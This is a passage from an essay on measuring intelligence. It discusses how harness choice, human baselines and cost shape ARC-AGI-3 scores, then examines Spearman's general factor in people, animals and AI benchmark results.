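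Some critics would object even to a high score earned honestly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define AGI so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet's own argument supports this worry, since a person who gets very good at ARC puzzles has acquired a skill, and a tester would have to know how they acquired it.

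### One model with two scores

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the model's working memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both harnesses use the same private games.

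The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

A harness can also change which of two models scores higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Opus 5 on the official test, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and condensed histories, and with these settings Sol scored higher than Opus 5. The comparison was not fully equal, because nobody reported rerunning Opus 5 with its own best settings.

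The foundation ruled out harnesses for official scores in its April paper. It had seen a harness, written by Duke University researchers who knew some of the public games, raise Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and leave it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1 per cent came from the researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet later rejected only harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report the settings and the cost.

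The rule is sensible, but it still leaves two legitimate scores for Astra. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer in at least one respect. The people who tested the games had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter's score also fits better with Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence, which is based on the best a system can do. Either score measures the model together with its harness, so there is no single value for how well Astra learns until someone chooses a harness.

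The same choice affects claims about progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The improvement is still very large when both models use the same harness, from 7.8 to 62.7, or when both use retained reasoning and condensed histories, from 38.3 in OpenAI's test to 99.9 in ARC Prize's.

### What "humans can solve 100 per cent" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, which is true because of how it chose the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. It tested 414 candidates this way and kept 135. It had no similar rule to remove games that were too hard for machines.

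The 100 per cent therefore describes people as a group. No one person necessarily solved all the games, and the average person would score much lower. Suppose two of ten players finish all five levels of a game at the baseline, and the other eight match it on three levels and then give up. The game counts as solvable by humans, but the players' average score is 52 per cent. The foundation's paper gives no average for the real players, though it reports that for many of the games, at least six of the ten players finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in the 2025 preview, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, most of them successfully. These people were volunteers playing public games.

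Scores also depend on which human baseline the foundation chooses. At the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation was using roughly the median player among those who completed the level. This median excludes players who gave up, so it represents a better player than the typical tester. Anyone who needs 50 per cent more actions than the baseline scores only 44 per cent for the level.

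On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. This is strong evidence that it works out these games with less trial and error than a typical person who succeeds at them. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it acknowledges that this prediction failed.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His claim is limited to the benchmark. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games are small, and their rules never change or involve chance. Each game has a fixed goal, whereas a person starting a new job or raising a child often has to decide what the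 goal should be. The test also covers learning only over minutes. A model can master a game by keeping notes and still have to start again the next time, like the person with amnesia.

### Whether evolution counts as experience

A foal can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby needs about a year. The foal learns very little in those hours, because evolution has already supplied nearly everything it needs to walk. A tester who ignored what each was born with would conclude that the foal learns much faster.

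Comparisons between people and LLMs have the same problem. An adult starting an ARC game has had decades of experience, and human ancestors had hundreds of millions of years of dealing with objects and other animals, while the model has its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its competition, expresses the hope that ARC-AGI-3 will allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. But the test starts counting at the first move, so it measures how efficiently a person and a model learn a new game after evolution, childhood or training has already prepared them.

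One could instead compare a newborn with an untrained network. People then look like much more efficient learners, because an LLM is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Defenders of LLMs can reply that the newborn isn't untrained, because evolution was the human equivalent of the model's training.

How strong this reply is depends on how one measures evolution. Measured by the number of trials, it was vast, since every ancestor's life was a trial. But it could pass on only the information that fits in a fertilised egg. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes in a common format, more than 400 times as much.

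Chollet's formula fits the second way of counting. It counts the information in the starting state, however much it took to produce, so evolution counts only through what it left in the newborn. Calling this information a prior or experience doesn't change the total, because the formula adds the two. The same rule has to apply to machines, so if the comparison starts with a finished model, its training data counts only through what remains in the parameters. This seems the fairest approach in principle, but nobody can carry it out, because only information relevant to the task counts. For a maze game, one would have to know how much of the solution is already in a genome, a childhood or a trillion words of text.

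Restricting the tests to core knowledge partly solves this problem, as long as everyone taking them has that knowledge. It works better for people and LLMs than it would for a crow. A crow could take ARC-AGI-3 by pecking at a touchscreen and would not need instructions, so the test suits animals better than a written one would. But most people already know that pressing keys moves something on a screen and that games have levels, and LLMs have read about both. The crow would have to learn all this during the test, and each peck it made while learning would count against its score.

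### Counting computation, money and energy

Efficiency is skill relative to some resource, and the only resource Chollet's formula counts is information. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. A system that reasons for an hour and makes one move counts as more efficient than one that makes two quick moves.

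The foundation chose to measure actions because people and machines both use them. Astra uses actions more efficiently than a typical successful player, but it costs about 26 times as much per game as a human tester. Its run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize suggests energy as a closer comparison. A brain uses about 20 watts, which would cost 0.067 cents a game at ordinary electricity prices, so the model costs roughly 500,000 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and staff, while the figure for the brain leaves out the rest of the body and the price of food. A proper comparison would need the electricity the model used, which ARC Prize does not give.

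A developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, but every person has to grow up separately. Training looks very wasteful if its whole cost is assigned to a single game, but the cost per use may be tiny if it is divided among a billion uses. Neither figure measures how the model learns, since the cost per use falls as more people use the model, even though the model stays the same.

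ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score without combining them into one measure. Astra needs fewer actions than most people who finish the games, but people need far less money. To say which learns more efficiently overall, someone would have to decide how many dollars each saved action is worth.

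## The general factor in human and animal test scores

The choice of tasks and weights would matter less if anyone who did well at one mental task also did well at the rest. This is roughly true of people, as psychologists have known for over a century, and it is the main evidence that intelligence is a single property.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported tests on pupils at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. At the preparatory school he took the boys' examination results in four subjects, adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical ability. He also played them pairs of notes and asked which was higher. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

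| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between music and mathematics. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many other sets of tests and populations. It is a tendency with many exceptions, such as the school's best musician, who was far from the top in his studies.

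Spearman thought the true correlations were higher still, because measurement errors lower the observed correlation between two tests. His correction divides the observed correlation by √(a × b), where a and b are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected figure is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same marks.

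He then applied the correction to the boys, comparing what their school subjects had in common with what pitch and music had in common. Two versions of the formula gave 1.04 and 0.96, which Spearman averaged to 1. He concluded that all intellectual activities draw on one "common fundamental Function". But no true correlation can exceed 1, so the corrections were rough, and his main figures came from only 22 boys. When he recalculated the results of an earlier study of about 1,100 children, he found a correlation of just 0.19 between fast reactions and teachers' ratings of ability. Later research has supported the positive manifold much better than it has supported Spearman's claim that a single function explains nearly all of it.

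### How to extract a general factor

The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that accounts for most of what the tests in a battery have in common. Researchers often find it with principal component analysis. Suppose many people take three tests, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.5.

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3.
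2. Look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable here, the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each.
3. Calculate the variance of this sum. It is ⅓ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2, because each of the three pairs counts twice.

The first component accounts for two thirds of the total variance, and two others account for the rest. A person's score on the first component shows where they stand among the people who took the tests.

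If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The share therefore depends on both the number of tests and how strongly they correlate.

| Number of tests | Correlation between each pair | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 38% |
| 11 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50.5% |

Even three unrelated tests have a first component that covers a third of the variance, so a percentage means little without the number of tests. The percentage also depends on the method. Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, accounts only for the variance that the tests share. In the example of three correlated tests, it finds a factor that covers half the variance instead of two thirds.

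*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts *g*'s usual share in people at around 40 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor in AI systems, gives 40 to 60 per cent for people. Spearman's table, analysed the same way as the three tests, gives about 68 per cent, which is unusually high.

### The abilities below *g*

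*g* typically accounts for about half of the differences between people's scores. The rest come from errors of measurement, skills peculiar to one test, and abilities that several tests share. In Spearman's own data, for example, two tests of Latin and two of French correlated more highly within each language than across the languages. After correction, the two languages correlated at 0.86 instead of 1, so the tests of each language shared something that the tests of the other lacked.

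The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the most widely accepted description of human abilities today. It arranges them in three layers, with *g* at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have acquired through experience. The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities. John Carroll based his version on more than 460 sets of test scores. According to Bryan (2020), psychologists accept layered models of this kind because they fit people's performance better than the alternatives.

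A test of vocabulary and a test of general knowledge correlate partly through *g* and partly through crystallised knowledge. Two people with the same *g* can therefore have quite different profiles, with one reasoning better about new problems and the other knowing much more. The theory thus partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether human intelligence is one ability or many, but it leaves open what *g* is.

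### Whether *g* is a cause or a summary

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Nobody seriously disputes the regularity, and Spearman believed in the capacity as well. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he had trouble defining it but thought of it as "mental energy", and others have since proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain. Such a cause would help in building a common scale, because researchers could look for it in a crow, or perhaps in a machine. If *g* only summarised how people's scores correlate, as a share index summarises share prices without moving them, there would be no such cause to look for.

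The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. If a test score is the sum of its elements, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number each test uses, or 250/500 = 0.5. Three such tests produce the same correlations as the worked example, so the first component again covers two thirds of the variance. About 125 elements are in all three tests, but these vary independently, so there is no single ability behind the scores. With twenty such tests, there would almost certainly be no element common to all of them, yet each pair would still correlate at about 0.5.

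Thomson's model also accounts for the best evidence that Spearman had. If all the tests depend on one function, each correlation should be the product of two numbers, one for each test, that measure how strongly the test depends on it. The ratio between a test's correlation with classics and its correlation with mathematics should then be the same for every other test. In Spearman's table it is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch. In Thomson's model, if one test draws on a fraction p of the elements and another on a fraction q, their correlation is √p × √q. This is also a product of one number for each test, so both models predict the same pattern and the correlations can't show which is right.

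Two later theories explain the positive manifold in other ways. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. In this theory, abilities start out independent, and growth in one promotes growth in the others. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from books, and that knowledge makes further words easier to learn. In a simplified version with two abilities, suppose the final level of each equals its own starting potential plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the starting potentials are unrelated, the final levels correlate at about 0.47.

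Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, holds that most tests need some of the same executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, along with skills particular to the subject. Weak executive processes are a bottleneck that good specific skills cannot make up for. Suppose two children each manage the specialised part of a puzzle 80 per cent of the time, whether it involves words or shapes, but one manages the executive part 90 per cent of the time and the other 50. The first child solves 72 per cent of both kinds of puzzle and the second 40 per cent. Their scores would seem to show a difference in general ability, even though the difference came from a few executive processes.

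Psychologists who believe that *g* is real reply that independently designed test batteries yield nearly the same general factor. Krakauer cites a correlation of more than 0.95 between the factors from different batteries. This shows that *g* is not an accident of one set of questions. However, Thomson's model predicts a similar correlation. If two batteries each contain twenty tests, and every test draws on a random half of the elements, people's total scores on the two batteries correlate at about 0.95.

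They also point to biological evidence. Burkart and colleagues report that *g* is partly heritable and is related to brain size, cortical thickness and processing efficiency. It also predicts school results, job performance and survival better than specific abilities do. But they add that *g* appears to belong to the brain as a system rather than to one location. A summary measure can have all these features. Height, for example, is highly heritable and depends on nutrition, yet it is the combined length of many bones, and thousands of genetic variants affect it.

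A better argument against Thomson's model is that nobody has identified his elements. Its supporters can therefore explain almost any correlation after the fact by claiming that the two tests share more elements. The link between *g* and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is more specific. Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72 between the two, and researchers in some studies could not distinguish them. This fits a single cause and process overlap theory equally well.

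An experiment could in principle show whether *g* is a single cause or a summary, which correlations cannot. If *g* is a cause, raising it should improve performance on every test that depends on it. If it is a summary, training one ability should mostly help with tasks that use that ability. Burkart and colleagues describe cases in which people who trained their working memory also improved in general intelligence, but many training programmes had no such effect, and the successful ones may only have taught people better strategies. The question is still open, and for a common scale the burden of proof seems to me to lie with those who say that *g* is a cause.

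### Mice and pigeons

Animals provide another way to study *g*, since scientists can control their upbringing and examine their brains. These animals cannot take a Wechsler test, so researchers have to build a new set of tests for each species.

In one of the best-known studies, *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), Matzel, Han and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks. The tasks relied on different motives, which was an improvement on earlier work in which mice did every task to escape from water. In that work, a mouse that hated water might have done well at every task without being clever. All ten correlations between tasks were positive, and the first factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

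The mice's scores on different tasks were much less closely related than people's, although the factor covered a similar share of the variance. The average correlation between the mice's five tests was only 0.22, and only two of the ten correlations were statistically significant on their own. By the formula above, five tests with that average correlation give a share of 38 per cent. A human battery of eleven tests with a first component of 50 per cent has an average correlation of about 0.45.

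In *Assessing Reliability, Heritability and General Cognitive Ability*, Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues (2005) tested mice on mazes, object exploration and puzzles that required digging through sawdust or pulling the plunger from a syringe to reach chocolate. The general factor accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in their first group of 84 mice but only 23 per cent in a second group of 167. Part of the drop is a mathematical effect of using a longer battery for the second group. They also compiled earlier results, including a 2003 study of 60 mice by Charles Locurto and colleagues in which 11 of the 57 correlations were negative, the average correlation was 0.12 and no general factor emerged.

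Poor measurement may explain some of the weak correlations. Galsworthy and colleagues found that many of their tasks gave unreliable scores. If scores on each of two tasks correlate at 0.5 when the task is repeated, a true correlation of 0.4 between the tasks will appear as 0.2. Spearman's correction can adjust for this, but it can also overshoot, as it did when it gave him a correlation of 1.04.

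Laboratory mice also live in unusually uniform conditions. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* tested wild animals and reports no significant correlations between tasks. The first component covered 20.4 per cent of the variance, and one task contributed negatively to it. The study followed a convention that a general factor exists if every task contributes positively and the first component covers more than 30 per cent of the variance, and its results met neither condition. But the 30 per cent threshold is a poor one, since the first component of three unrelated tasks would automatically exceed it.

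Results from birds depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, remembering a picture over a delay, adapting when the rewarded choice changed, and reacting quickly. Their analysis of all four tasks produced two components, and the tasks did not all contribute in the same direction to either one. When they left out the reaction-time task, the remaining tasks all contributed positively to the first component. They had reason to doubt that task because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to peck. Still, a finding that depends on excluding one task in a sample of 22 is weak evidence. The birds also ranged in age from 1 to 18 years, and age differences alone can make scores rise and fall together.

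Reviews of the field are cautious. Burkart and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but say that researchers still have to show that the statistical factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Rodent studies increasingly do this, for example by linking the factor to working memory, while work on primates and birds lags behind. Flaim and Blaisdell (2020), in *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence*, call the animal results inconsistent, with some similarities to humans. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (2020), a meta-analysis, warns that researchers who misapply factor methods can find factors that are not there. It estimates the average correlation between animals' cognitive tasks at about 0.18, so many species probably show a weak positive manifold.

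### Children and other apes

Primates should be the most informative animals to compare with people, but the results conflict. Banerjee and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, reported a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Herrmann and Call (2012), in *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, looked for chimpanzees that excelled at all tasks and instead found clusters of abilities.

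Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the most important comparison with humans in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave much the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under a moving cup or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as learning to open a tube by watching someone do it, or following a person's gaze.

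In the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. In the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about half as often. On these results, whether young children are more intelligent than chimpanzees depends on which tasks the test includes.

The comparison is imperfect because the apes had to follow a human's gaze, while the children were dealing with their own species. The result also depends on the children's age, since ten-year-olds would surely have beaten the chimpanzees at the physical tasks too. Even so, the study seriously challenges the view that a single quantity explains the gap between children and apes. If children simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on every task that depends on it, and furthest ahead on the tasks that depend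 on it most.

In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann and colleagues went on to analyse how individuals differed within each species. They found separate physical, social and spatial factors in the children. In the chimpanzees, spatial ability was again separate, but the physical and social tasks shared a single factor. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* describes a review of 40 years of research in which the reviewers warn against assuming that skills cluster in animals as they do in people.

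### Why a factor within each species cannot rank them

Scientists could not use a general factor to say which species is the most intelligent, even if much better evidence showed the same strong factor in people, crows and mice.

A correlation between two tests depends on how far each individual scores from the group's average. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each individual's distances from the average on the two tests, averages the products over the group, and divides by the spread of the scores. If every crow scored 50 points more on a test, the average would also rise by 50, so each crow's distance from it would stay the same. The correlations, and any factor extracted from them, would not change.

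Here are the average scores of three imaginary species on three tests. Within each species, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, so the first principal component accounts for two thirds of the variance.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Species B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Species C | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Species B scores higher than species A on every test. Species C scores far higher than A on one test and far lower on another, so ranking C against A requires a decision about how to weight the tests. Someone who saw only the correlations within each species could not tell these cases apart, or even tell that the species differed. The average score on the general factor is zero within each species because the method measures each individual against its own species' average.

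For the same reason, the positive manifold among people is not evidence that a crow and a person have different amounts of one thing. Dogs might well have a general factor, and among both dogs and people, individuals with good eyesight might tend to have a good sense of smell too. Dogs would still be better than people at smelling and worse at seeing fine detail, so the correlation between the two abilities would be positive within each species and negative between them.

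*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) uses two diseases to make the related point that what makes people differ in a trait may be only a small part of what produces it. Both diseases require a genetic defect and a particular diet. Phenylketonuria can damage the brain if a person has a certain mutation and eats phenylalanine, a common component of food. Scurvy develops if a person can't make vitamin C and doesn't eat enough of it. Doctors call phenylketonuria genetic because nearly everyone eats phenylalanine but few people have the mutation. They blame scurvy on diet because no human can make vitamin C, but people differ in how much of it they eat.

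The factor analysis that yields *g* detects only what varies within the group tested. Nearly every human can learn a language, so having this ability contributes little to differences among people, though it may account for much of the difference between people and mice. Whatever makes one person score higher than another, such as slightly faster processing, need not be what enables people to do things that no mouse can do.

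Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked instead for a factor in the differences between species, treating each of 62 primate species as a single test-taker. They searched some 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food, and found that a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance. Unlike a factor found within one species, this one gives species different scores. But because it is based on reports about whole species in the wild, it cannot score an individual chimpanzee, let alone a person, and it applies only where biologists have counted the same kinds of behaviour.

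### What a fair comparison between species would require

To compare two groups on one ability, a tester has to give both groups the same tests and show that the tests measure the same thing in each. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It means that two individuals with the same amount of the ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of a test score is

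score = baseline + loading × ability + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the baseline is what someone of zero ability (the average of a reference group) would score. Invariance then makes three demands, each stricter than the last.

- The same tests must depend on the same factor in both groups.
- Their loadings must match, so that an extra unit of ability adds as many points in one group as in the other.
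- Their baselines must match too. Only then does a difference in average scores reflect a difference in ability.

Suppose a memory test on a touchscreen has a loading of 5 in both people and crows, but a baseline of 10 in people and 4 in crows, because the crows find the screen strange. A person with an ability of 2 scores 10 + 5 × 2 = 20, while a crow with the same ability scores 4 + 5 × 2 = 14. A tester who assumes that the baselines match will estimate the crow's ability as (14 − 10) / 5 = 0.8 instead of 2. The tester could not detect this mistake from the correlations among crows, because the strange screen lowers every crow's score by the same six points.

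There is evidence that comparisons between species fail even the less strict demands. Herrmann and colleagues found different factors in children and chimpanzees, which suggests that the same tests do not group together in the same way in both species. Loadings also seem to differ. Flaim and Blaisdell note in their pigeon study that learning which cue leads to a reward is related to the general factor in mice and birds, but an early study of children found no relation between IQ and learning which picture led to a reward. Researchers have to use harder versions, such as memorising arbitrary pairs of words, to find a relation in people. Flaim and Blaisdell suspect that a task that seems trivial to people may be novel and demanding for an animal that has never taken a test.

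The tests given to humans and animals also often differ. Researchers nearly always test birds on holding back an impulse, but seldom study how this ability relates to *g* in people. They often time people on very simple tasks, where faster responses correlate weakly but consistently with higher *g*, but rarely do the same with animals.

Comparisons are easier when the groups are closely related. In one well-designed study, *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, scientists gave the same ten cognitive tests to 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs, which live in the same forest and have much the same senses and hands. They chose some tests to suit the animals' ways of life and others with no obvious connection to how the animals live. Within a single species, Matzel, Grossman and colleagues compared young and old mice on seven learning tasks,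 and the old mice did worse on five. Even then, testers have to rule out the possibility that old mice do worse only because they see or swim less well.

Even when test-takers share the same biology, a test may not measure the same thing in every group. Wicherts and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, compared people who had taken the same tests in different decades and found that measurement invariance failed. The rise in raw scores was therefore not simply a rise in the general factor. Since what a test measures can change between human generations, a tester needs strong evidence before assuming that it measures the same thing in a person and a crow.

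## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI systems much as they do in people and mice, with models in place of individuals and benchmarks in place of tests. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, a pattern called a positive manifold, and the correlations are higher than those among people. It is less clear what causes these correlations or whether they have anything to do with human *g*.

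### Models as test-takers

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In March 2024 the site had results for 3,862 models, but many were slight variations on one another. Including them all would have been a bit like studying human intelligence in a sample full of identical twins, so they kept only 591 that seemed reasonably distinct. The 12 tests covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

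All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory beneath it, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. Scores on questions about law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous subjects correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. People's knowledge varies much more from subject to subject, so a good doctor may know very little law.

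The high correlations are partly due to the tests themselves. Several had hundreds or thousands of questions, which a model can answer without getting tired, so measurement error lowered the correlations very little. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar, and none was spatial. But even the verbal tests in the Wechsler battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so similar content probably doesn't fully explain the high correlations.

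Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that models are an unusual population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes within months. A factor found among one year's models may not appear among the next year's.

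A strong factor also doesn't mean the models are capable. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 per cent on every benchmark. They differ in only one way, so the first component explains all of the variance, even though all three models are very weak. The factor describes how the members of a group differ, so a single model can't have one. Gignac and Szodorai would define AGI by what artificial systems' performances have in common, which means a group of very weak models could show AGI. Ilić and Gignac accept this consequence and expect AGI in this sense to appear at every level of performance.

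### How the factor changed as models improved

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because developers rarely report every benchmark for every model. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). Among these 19 models, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

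That figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, only nine models had complete scores, and the first component explained 62 per cent of the variance. Scores on MMLU-Pro and on programming were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

Differences in release date also inflate the figure. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, and benchmark scores could correlate for the same reason. To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The correlations were still all positive, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others. However,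 a straight line may not remove the whole trend, since scores level off as they approach 100 per cent.

Krakauer then analysed four periods separately, using four benchmarks so that more models had complete scores.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
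| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He explains the rise and fall by how developers worked. Until early 2024 they mostly used one method, training larger models on more text, and the models improved at everything at once. After that they began to specialise. Some models learned to reason at length before answering, while others had extra training in programming or learned to use tools such as web search. On this reading, the general factor still dominates, but specialised abilities are growing. Krakauer compares recent models to a group of foxes, who know many things, hidden inside a hedgehog, who knows one big thing.

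The samples are very small, and Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional. He says the second factor he seems to see in the last period cannot be tested at all. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so three components have to cover all the variance. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the largest component would cover about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Chance alone would therefore produce about the 64 per cent found for the last period, and roughly the 79 per cent found for the first.

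The two middle periods are more informative. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark thousands of times to see how much of the variance the first component would explain if the benchmarks were unrelated. With seven models, it explained 64 per cent or more only about one time in twenty, so the observed 80 per cent is good evidence of a general factor. On the five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent in the first of these periods to 77 per cent in the second, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this fall to real differences in how developers built the models.

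It could also have happened without any specialisation. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general level plus an unrelated strength or weakness, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, the first component of five benchmarks covers about 93 per cent of the variance. If that standard deviation falls to 10, the first component covers about 79 per cent, although each model is as uneven as before. Something like this may well have happened in 2024, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for models' scores to differ.

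Krakauer also looked for specialisation directly, by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce that average, even if gaining in one ability never harmed another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What is left for each model then adds up to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4.

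The pattern among the leftovers is better evidence, because the calculation doesn't determine which pairs correlate positively. Competition mathematics correlated positively with difficult science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while school arithmetic and difficult science correlated negatively (−0.80). Long reasoning and routine execution may therefore be partly separate skills. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science dropped from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, and no second component passed the shuffling test in any of Krakauer's seven analyses. Specialisation alongside the general factor is plausible, but he has not yet shown that it is growing.

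### What produces the factor

Improvement over time explains part of the general factor in Krakauer's data. It explains less in Ilić and Gignac's data, because most of their models appeared within a few months of one another, so something else must make some models better than others at nearly everything.

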